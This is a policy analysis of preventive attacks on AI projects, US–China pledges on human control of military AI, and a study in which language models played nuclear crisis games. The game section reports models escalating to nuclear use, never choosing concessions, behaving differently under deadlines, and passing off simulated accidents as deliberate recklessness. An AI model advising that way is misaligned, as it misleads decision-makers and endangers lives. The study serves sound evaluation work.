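Hendrycks and colleagues describe a kind of preventive attack, which a state makes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Suppose states A and B share something worth 1 in each of five periods. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes the full value in all remaining periods. B has an even chance of winning today, so it expects 2.4 from war (half of 5, minus 0.1).

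Suppose A is building an AI system that will cut B's chance of winning a war to 0.1 from the second period onwards. To keep the peace, A can offer B all of the first period's value, which is 1. After that, B would expect only 0.3 from a war over the remaining four periods, so A would have no reason to offer it more. Waiting therefore yields B at most 1.3, which is less than it expects from attacking immediately, so it attacks.

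If B's chance will fall only to 0.4, a later war would be worth 1.5 to B, so B can get up to 2.5 by waiting. A deal is then possible if A concedes at least 0.9 of the first period. With these numbers, B prefers to attack whenever it expects its chance to fall below 0.375.

A would prefer a deal in the dangerous case too. It could promise B all of the first period and 0.36 of each later one. That would give B 2.44 and A 2.56, more than each would get by fighting. But once A was strong, nothing would make it keep the promise. Fearon identified this problem in states that cannot bind themselves to future restraint.

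Making war more destructive helps less than one might expect, because it also weakens any threat B could make later. In the dangerous case, B still attacks unless war harms each side by more than 1.5, or 30 percent of everything at stake. A nuclear war would do far more harm than that, so B's fear of A's AI should not lead it to start one while both can retaliate. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon concludes that AGI will not end this mutual vulnerability, so he sees less reason for extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. If he is right, superintelligence threatens a nuclear power's survival much less than Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

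Sabotage can be attractive even when war is not. Suppose attempting a covert attack would lower B's payoff by 0.1, and success would keep its chance of winning at 0.5, making its position in the last four periods worth 1.9 instead of 0.3. The attack is better for B than waiting if it has more than about a 6 percent chance of working. If A's reprisals increased the reduction to 1, B would need a chance above 62.5 percent, so small, deniable attacks are the hardest to prevent.

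The effect of sabotage also has to last. If it delays A's system by only one period, B soon faces the same choice with four periods left. B can then expect 1.9 from war and at most 1.2 from waiting, so it still prefers to attack.

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash studied these pressures in more detail in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies it to AGI. The example above contains four plausible variables: how far the balance of power will shift, how soon, how much the attacker would lose, and how likely the attack is to work. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI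 than to prevent someone else's. A likely reason is that a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast.

That finding is awkward for MAIM, which focuses on threats from the state that is behind. But both sides' beliefs matter. The newsletter Import AI pointed out, in discussing the RAND work, that telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare but could also persuade them that they have to attack.

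### Seeing a rival cross the line

Most critics doubt that a government could know when to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and that outsiders might misjudge even a visible one. Hendrycks and Khoja summarise a criticism by Jason Ross Arnold, who warns that sudden jumps in capability could surprise states. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also worry that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early.

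Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race for superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch rival projects closely, and describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise treats China as a capable spy that will track American progress carefully. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

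This answer is only partly convincing, because even good spying produces false alarms. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that a rival has begun fully automated research. Suppose also that an intelligence service detects such research 90 percent of the time when it is happening, and wrongly reports it 10 percent of the time when it is not. Only about a third of the service's warnings would then be correct. The uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but under a policy of sabotage each false warning could lead to an attack.

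Inspections would reduce the errors, and Hendrycks and Khoja rely on them for the more stable forms of MAIM. But an inspector who can tell that a data centre is harmless has also learned where it is and how it works, so a state that already fears sabotage has good reason not to let inspectors in.

Even with perfect information, rivals might not agree on what they were seeing. Wildeford and Delaney describe a "salami slicing problem", in which a state approaches superintelligence in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A laboratory might automate half of its research, then most of it, and keep a few people to approve the results. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research is a usable red line, and that deterrence does not require exact ones. Courts enforce laws that contain words like "reasonable". American generals have left unclear which cyberattacks on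 infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the US power grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that vague threats can deter, but their example of the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas few outsiders could tell who was doing the research inside a laboratory. The grid might also have stayed on for reasons other than deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja are more persuasive when they suggest that governments keep discussing specific developments, so that each learns what worries the others.

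David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. An earlier line would give rivals more time but also cover more harmless research, so states would have less reason to accept it.

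### Would the threat change a leader's plans?

Rehman and colleagues argue that a threat of sabotage might fail even if the government making it could see the line and say where it was, because a state that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Either way it has no superintelligence, whereas carrying on gives it at least a chance of success.

Like any attempt at denial, the threat deters only if it lowers the chance of success enough that trying no longer seems worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues say that superintelligence could bring a lasting monopoly on power. This belief makes rivals willing to commit sabotage, but the more strongly the leading state holds it, the more that state expects to gain and the less a small chance of success will discourage it.

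The leading state might also reach superintelligence before its rivals act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, in which one of the three RAND critics returns to the subject, argues that such a state could then prevent its rivals from attacking. That prospect gives the leading state a reason to hurry and to keep its work secret.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to automated research could push the state towards slower and safer methods. Protecting its project would use up money it could have spent on research, and if it fortified its data centres and refused all talks, rivals would learn something about its intentions.

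The point about methods is the proposal's best answer to Rehman and colleagues' objection. A state that gives up only fully automated research keeps its AI industry, its products and most of its military uses of AI, so it would lose much less by stopping than by being sabotaged. This makes the objection much weaker, but it remains strong against a broader threat to attack any project that might lead to AGI.

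The argument that a state reveals its intentions by fortifying its data centres is weaker. A state might fortify them because it wants dominance, or because it has learned that its rivals plan to sabotage them.

A rival might not want to make the threat. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could let the United States lead, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would interrupt the research China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Wildeford and Delaney add that many people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand superintelligence. They may be right, but a threat that depends on that change is not yet strong.

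### How a strike could lead to war

An attack on an AI project might also provoke the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider this before sabotaging an American project, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous.

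Hendrycks and Khoja use the same ambiguous American threat as evidence that deterrence can work without exact red lines. That evidence is hard to reconcile with their proposal. If fear of nuclear retaliation protects the US power grid, it should also protect the power stations that supply American data centres, which are among the targets on the MAIM ladder. A Chinese threat of sabotage therefore becomes less believable as the American threat becomes more reliable.

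Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. Even if outsiders accepted this, the state under attack would probably regard its project as legitimate research and the sabotage as aggression, and its own view would determine whether it hit back.

A limited response might not deter the saboteur. Mueller observes that a state losing the AI race might welcome the loss of both sides' projects, like a chess player who gives up a rook to take a queen. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than an equal attack on the rival's AI, which makes escalation more likely.

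Covert sabotage reduces this risk, because a victim that doesn't know who attacked it may not respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can identify the attacker, since a developer who expects sabotage from somewhere may hold back. This is a good reply to the objection that MAIM requires attribution. But they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far, and an anonymous attack that looks like a software fault can't do this. If the victim does suspect an attack, it may blame the wrong state. Governments would therefore have to choose between making sabotage easier to deny and sending a clear message.

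The critics and supporters also assume different targets. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the threat not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja focus on the data centres that train the most advanced models, which are too large and hot to put underground easily, and on the supply chains for AI hardware, which they think a powerful state could block for months or years. An attacker would need far fewer strikes to interrupt one training run than to cripple a national industry, but the victim of an interrupted run could start again elsewhere.

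### Iraq, Iran and earlier attempts to stop a weapon

States have attacked nuclear programmes before, with mixed results. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that was not yet operating. Iraq did not retaliate effectively, but it secretly expanded its nuclear work and turned to enriching uranium. Outsiders discovered how far the programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq's leaders more determined to have one.

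Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program that covertly attacked Iran's uranium enrichment equipment, as a model for secret attacks on AI training. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued enriching uranium. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed within days. Afterwards, international inspectors could not verify where all of Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

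These cases support the claim that a determined state can reach valuable sites, even well-protected ones, but they offer less support for MAIM as a form of deterrence. Iraq and Iran both knew that they might be attacked and kept working anyway, so the threat did not deter them and the attackers had to carry it out. In both countries, the attack also left outsiders less certain about what remained. If the same happened to an AI project, the next warning of a secret breakthrough would be harder to check.

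AI is also easier to move than a reactor. A trained model is a set of files, and copies in other buildings would survive a strike on the data centre that produced it. An attack during training could destroy more, but the developer would keep its methods and its staff. Without further attacks or an agreement, an attack would probably delay the developer by one period, as in the example above.

Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, which is the most important difference between those cases and a US–China confrontation. A closer precedent may be China's own nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials seriously considered crippling it in the early 1960s. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Washington has more reason for caution now that China can destroy American cities.

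### Strikes on data centres in 2026

Data centres have already been attacked. On 1 March 2026, during a war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three sites run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), the company confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain.

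Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon's facilities. Two of the three groups of data centres in the company's Emirates region went offline. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted Amazon's warning that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

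The attacks show that drones can put a large data centre out of action, and that repairs take time. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are physically vulnerable. But the facilities hit were within easy reach of Iran and provided cloud services to ordinary customers, and there is no sign that the strikes interrupted the training of an advanced model. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas, or an American one on a data centre in central China, would have to reach much further, into the territory of a nuclear power.

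The strikes also provide little evidence about escalation, because Iran was already at war and nobody had to decide whether an attack on a data centre justified going to war. Iran also didn't show the restraint that MAIM calls for, because it disrupted ordinary commercial services in two other countries.

### What RAND's game theory adds

Two RAND papers use game theory to examine whether rivals would hold back if each expected the other to race. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal development and faster development with less attention to risk. One country will reach AGI first and gain more than the other. If either accelerates, the model lowers both countries' payoffs to represent dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

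Suppose the first country to reach AGI gains 10 and the second gains 2. If only one accelerates, it has a three in four chance of coming first. If both or neither accelerate, the chances are even. The table shows the average result for two levels of shared loss.

| | Shared cost of 1 | Shared cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for that country, 3 for the other | 5 for that country, 1 for the other |
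| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With a shared cost of 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 5, although they would have had 6 if neither had accelerated. With a shared cost of 3, a country has no reason to accelerate if it trusts the other not to, but it still accelerates if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues calculate the dividing line by multiplying the advantage of coming first by the extra chance of winning that acceleration brings, which here is 8 times 0.25, or 2. Restraint can be stable if the shared cost is higher than this.

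The model does not include sabotage, but one can add it as a penalty for accelerating. With a shared cost of 1, an expected penalty above 1 makes mutual restraint stable, and a penalty above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. MAIM could therefore work in principle. The objections about detection and credibility are reasons the real penalty might be too small.

The researchers also let the game run over many rounds, with a chance that AGI arrives in each. In the version where countries choose one approach and keep to it, restraint depends on how much they gain before AGI arrives. With a shared loss of 1 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, careful development has to bring a country about 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. At a 50 percent chance, it has to bring 1 more. Cooperation therefore becomes harder as AGI gets closer, which is a reason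 to agree on limits early.

These results assume that both countries have the same information and agree about the risks and rewards, but much of the danger in a real race comes from disagreement about them. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would need ways to share information and check each other's promises, since each will accelerate if it thinks the other is accelerating.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) includes sabotage among the choices open to the United States and China. In his simplest model, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but whatever its rival does, each does better by sabotaging it, so they sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that both countries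 share, such as misuse or AI that does not follow its operators' intentions.

Root's result supports Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that rivals will be tempted to commit sabotage, but not their hope that this temptation will prevent conflict. The threat in MAIM works best when nobody has to carry it out, whereas in Root's model both sides carry it out and end up worse off. Neither paper establishes how large the real risks and rewards are, so they are more useful for identifying which conditions matter than for predicting what the United States or China will do.

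### Preparing to ride out a rival's lead

Some of the critics at RAND would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

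In the five-period example, a state attacks because it expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1. If its countermeasures kept that chance at 0.4, it could wait. Measures that keep its nuclear forces able to retaliate would also let it wait. Rideout would therefore reduce the fear that leads to preventive attack, without requiring anyone to detect a secret breakthrough or agree on a red line.

Rideout conflicts with MAIM because Frelinger and Mueller want to protect data centres, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to leave them exposed so that each can stop the other. Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that spare capacity and better defences do little to threaten anyone, although companies may resist paying for them. He also doubts that exposure would reassure a rival as it does with nuclear weapons, where a few warheads can do enormous damage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that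 a secret, heavily fortified race would cause panic, and that a rival might then attack while the fortifications were being built.

Both arguments have some merit, but they concern different kinds of protection. Backup sites, defences against theft and better ways of identifying an attacker reduce the damage from sabotage or accidents without hiding what a project is doing. A sealed underground complex for automated research would look much more like a bid for dominance. A government could adopt the ordinary protections and tell its rivals that it was not building such a complex, though they would want some way to check.

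The strongest argument for Rideout is that it avoids MAIM's main weakness, which is its reliance on believable threats. A state can improve its own defences whether or not its rival's threats are believable. But countermeasures might not keep up with a very fast advance, and protecting one country's AI industry does nothing to stop another country from losing control of its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues' narrow red line at fully automated research remains a useful subject for negotiation about that danger, even if threatening to bomb data centres is a poor way to enforce it.

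## The pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear and military decisions

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike may turn to machines to detect an attack and respond, because machines react faster than people. The United States and China have tried to rule out the most extreme form of this by agreeing that people should stay in charge. Their first agreement was about nuclear weapons, and the second seems to cover military decisions more widely, but the two governments have described the second differently.

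### From Lima to Shenzhen

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), Michael Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon until 2024, treats the agreement as evidence that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war.

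Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Two months earlier, at a summit in Washington, they had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also reached an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in three ways: first that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

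The Chinese account comes from the state news agency Xinhua. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The table compares the two accounts with the Lima agreement.

| | Lima | Shenzhen, according to Bessent | Shenzhen, according to Xinhua |
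|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI | "SI" | AI |
| Decisions covered | Use of nuclear weapons | "any military decisions", "major military actions" or a "major military operation" | None named |
| What people must do | Control the decision | Be "involved" | Control AI |
| Form | Agreement between the presidents | Agreement between the presidents | Xi's view of what both countries should do |

The difference between "SI" and "AI" is probably the least important one. Bessent was using the Trump administration's name for the technology, and Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American phrase. A formal agreement would still need to define the term, because a rule about superintelligence, read literally, would not cover any system that armed forces use today.

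English versions of Xinhua's report also differ slightly. Rediff (2026) has "security risks" where Global Times has "safety risks", probably because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. Neither version mentions military decisions. Xi's words in Shenzhen are consistent with Bessent's account but do not confirm it, since he could have used them without agreeing to anything new. He had said much the same at the White House in September, when he called for AI development to remain "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026).

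Neither government appears to have published a joint text, which would settle the matter. Washington had not released its own account of the talks by 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As of early December, the claim that China accepted a limit on military AI rests on what an American Treasury secretary said in a television interview.

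### What "involved" and "major" could mean

Suppose a commander approves an air campaign, and software then chooses 500 targets and sends aircraft to attack them. This satisfies Bessent's third version of the rule, because a person was involved in launching the operation. The first version covers any military decision, so a person would have to help choose each target. The second would require that only if an individual strike counts as a "major" action.

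A person could be "involved" by weighing the evidence and deciding, by having ten seconds to veto a machine's choice, or by having written the machine's instructions a year earlier. Even Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership was dead, might have met a requirement for human involvement, although the country's leaders would not have been in control. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would first have tried to contact the General Staff and, if nobody answered, given local commanders the authority to launch.

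The Lima agreement is therefore stricter but narrower, because it requires human control only over the use of nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch is a major military action, but a cyberattack on a warning satellite or an order to move missile trucks out of their garrisons might not be, and either could start a crisis that makes a launch likely. Two months before Shenzhen, Kimball complained that nuclear-armed states had not agreed on how to define the principle of a "human in the loop" or held sustained discussions about how each would apply it.

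The United States has gone further on its own. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis that come before it. Britain and France joined the United States that year in a paper on responsible practices for nuclear states. Horowitz lists all three, along with China, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

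Russia is not on his list. He points instead to Russian work on the Poseidon torpedo and Russian discussion of nuclear bombers without crews. The United States considered that option for its B-21 bomber, but the general in charge of US bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a person on board. The understanding Bessent described was between Trump and Xi only, although Vladimir Putin was in Shenzhen on the day they met, waiting for a three-way meeting with them.

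### How a machine can mislead the person in charge

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, falsely showed American missiles on their way. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the system.

Petrov's willingness to doubt the system was what mattered. His story is often told as a reason to keep people in the process, but an officer who believed the warning and passed it on would have been just as involved. Petrov's job also did not include deciding whether to fire, so a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons might not cover his post, whereas the American promise about "informing" decisions would.

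Oko did not use machine learning. A modern system could learn from data to recognise launches, but hardly any data exist on real nuclear attacks, so its designers would have to train it on simulated ones. It might then fail in a situation they had not imagined, or an enemy might deceive it. If it worked well for years, a government might cut the number of watch officers, or the officers might stop questioning it.

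Psychologists call this last problem automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people had to monitor a system. Those with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid did not point out, and they followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, crews of Patriot air-defence missiles fired on their own side because they wrongly trusted the system that distinguished friend from foe.

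A more accurate warning system can be more dangerous if officers trust it too much. Suppose an old system produces ten false alarms in 20 years, and sceptical officers pass on one in ten, so one reaches the country's leaders. A new AI system produces only two in the same period, but officers trust it so much that they are 80% likely to pass on each one. An average of 1.6 false alarms then reach the leaders, even though the new system produces a fifth as many.

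Horowitz expects such overconfidence mainly in the early years of a technology, when people believe it works better than it does. After some accidents they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading guns to better breech-loaders. With experience, trust comes to match performance, but nuclear forces offer few safe opportunities to learn from mistakes. He adds that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, where it makes people less likely to believe a false alarm.

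AI can influence a decision well before anyone considers a launch. Kimball worries that software will give a commander under pressure a list of responses that omits creative ones a person might have thought of. He also warns that AI-planned strikes with conventional weapons could hit sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. Horowitz notes a similar danger where the same command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a faster conventional war, leaders might also come to believe they could lose before they had time to think, which would make launch on warning more attractive.

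AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If analysts now need eight minutes to recognise a launch and software needs two, a leader gains six minutes of a missile flight that lasts at most 30 minutes. Horowitz takes this possibility seriously, and it is a good reason not to ban AI from warning systems altogether. But the benefit depends on leaders using the extra time to check the warning, and they might instead fire sooner.

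### What happened when AI models played nuclear crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could already draft the sort of advice Kimball worries about. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three of them behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself.

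On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

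In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a regional war. In 76 percent, a player at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning an attack on the rival's homeland. The table gives each model's results, counting wins only against the other two models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
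| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of its games | 79% | 64% |
| At least threatened a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | Never | Once, by choice | Twice, both through simulated accidents |
| Wins with no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Eight of the options were concessions to the rival, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

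GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models when there was no time limit, but it used them in every game with a deadline. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, just before time ran out, ordered a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Payne concludes that a model that seems cautious in one setting may not be cautious in another, so testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario.

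Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and a player could not tell a rival's accident from a deliberate attack. Some models used their own accidents to look more reckless than they were. A government trying to calm a crisis would instead want to explain what had happened.

Models were also aggressive in earlier experiments. In Payne's summary, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues gave a US–China crisis scenario to models and national security experts, and the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were also highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. These studies used older models, and Payne notes that such studies usually involve a single decision, which leaves no time for reputations to form.

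The games are weak evidence of how Trump or Xi would behave. Payne had no human players for comparison, and the experts in the 2024 study were not responsible for a real country. Some of the aggression may also come from Payne's instructions. He told the models that one leader was unpredictable, and Gemini then described its unpredictability as a strategy. At least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which probably helps explain why models argued for acting at once. Every game had a winner, whereas a real crisis can end in a compromise that both governments call a success.

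The samples are small, too. GPT-5.2's record without a deadline comes from four games against other models. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. He suggests that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons because they feel no fear. He also concedes that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since the world has only 80 years of experience with these weapons.

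The results are more useful as a warning about advice from these models. A leader who asked one for options might receive a fluent analysis of credibility and resolve in which every option was a form of pressure. If the leader picked one of those options, a human would have made the decision, which would satisfy both the Lima and the Shenzhen conditions. An adviser who had read Payne's results would at least know to ask what concessions the model had left out.

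### Who is most tempted to automate

Horowitz argues that the risk depends above all on how confident a state is in its second strike. Automation offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A government that is sure it can retaliate tomorrow has little reason to give up reliability in order to retaliate within minutes, but one that expects to lose its leaders or its weapons in the first hour may think the tradeoff worthwhile.

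Suppose an automatic trigger would raise a state's chance of retaliating after a surprise attack to 99 percent. That adds 4 percentage points for a state that already has a 95 percent chance, and 69 points, about 17 times as much, for a state with a 30 percent chance. Both take on the same risk of an accidental launch. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to use one, and thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons may reflect its weakness in conventional forces.

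Horowitz also thinks authoritarian governments may be more willing to automate because they worry that their officers will disobey. Automation lets a ruler rely on fewer people to carry out a launch order. But a ruler who distrusts officers may also hesitate to give power to software, a concern Horowitz acknowledges.

His argument is a prediction, and he says that evidence about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems is at best just beginning to appear. The prediction is plausible because it does not assume that leaders are reckless. It also makes the fears about submarines and mobile missiles more serious. If AI makes a state doubt that its hidden forces will survive, the state may automate its response even if those forces are safe. McNamara's reason for welcoming better-protected Soviet missiles applies here too, because a rival that feels secure has less need to be ready to launch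 instantly.

By the same reasoning, the states whose pledges are most needed are probably the least likely to make them. Horowitz expects vulnerable states to resist giving up automatic launch. China is a partial exception, since it joined the Lima agreement with a much smaller arsenal than America's. That makes its pledge more informative than a similar American one, though China may have judged automatic launch a bad idea regardless of the agreement.

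### What an unverifiable promise is worth

No outsider can check whether a government is keeping this pledge. An inspector could see a person sitting at a console but could not tell how readily that person would overrule the software. After the inspector left, the government could switch the software from giving advice to taking action. A nuclear power would probably not admit an inspector anyway, because anyone who understood its command network would know how to attack it.

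By Fearon's standard, then, the promise reveals little, since a government that planned to break it would also make it. How much this matters depends on what the government could gain by cheating. Horowitz points out that leaders generally want to keep control over nuclear weapons, and a secret automatic system would not deter a rival that did not know about it. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans then have less control over the outcome. A government that wanted this advantage would have to tell its rival about the system, and so break its promise openly.

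The pledge is more useful against automation meant to frighten a rival than against officers gradually coming to accept whatever the software recommends. The latter seems more likely, and a government might not notice it happening in its own forces.

Still, a state can keep the pledge without giving up any weapons or revealing how good its AI is, and Bessent insisted that the pledge had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. An officer who objects to an automatic system can cite the president's own commitment. Diplomats can also use it to ask questions that might otherwise sound like spying, such as what the other side means by "involved", which posts it always staffs, and how it trains people to challenge a machine's warning.

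Neither government could fully verify the other's answers, but the answers would show whether both had the same rule in mind. They could also help an enemy, because a detailed account of who checks a warning shows whom to deceive. A government could reduce that risk by describing its training and general rules without identifying particular posts.

Kimball wants nuclear states to make a formal commitment, preferably a binding one, and to discuss technical barriers that would stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear use. He also wants military officials to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits. The reports are more realistic than the audits, at least between rivals, because each government could decide what to include in its reports.

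An easier improvement would be for the United States and China to publish the same sentence about Shenzhen in both languages. A sentence that kept the word "control" from Lima and added the American promise about "informing" decisions would cover an officer in Petrov's position as well as the president. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If China refused to sign even that sentence, American officials would learn that Bessent had overstated the agreement.

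## What the United States told the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946

In 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union, an ally that might soon become a rival, that their countries were secretly building an atomic bomb. This was a harder choice than promising human control, which the United States and China could do without revealing anything about their weapons.

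### Bohr's appeal and the refusal at Hyde Park

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943, and the British government told him about the atomic bomb project. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it while the three countries were still allies. In a 1950 letter to the United Nations, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, he quoted his July 1944 memorandum, in which he had warned that without an agreement any temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He later added that every major technical enterprise would have to be open to international control, but gave few details of how this would work.

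Churchill met Bohr for half an hour in May 1944. Bohr's son, who was there, recalled that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys", according to johnw's newsletter article *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*. Roosevelt listened to Bohr for an hour and a half in August and seemed taken with his idea, but sided with Churchill within a month. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, the two leaders signed a short note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the project's British code name. They refused to inform "the world" about the bomb, a broader disclosure than Bohr had proposed, and ordered enquiries into his activities. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, wrote that he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, saw little danger that Bohr would be indiscreet.

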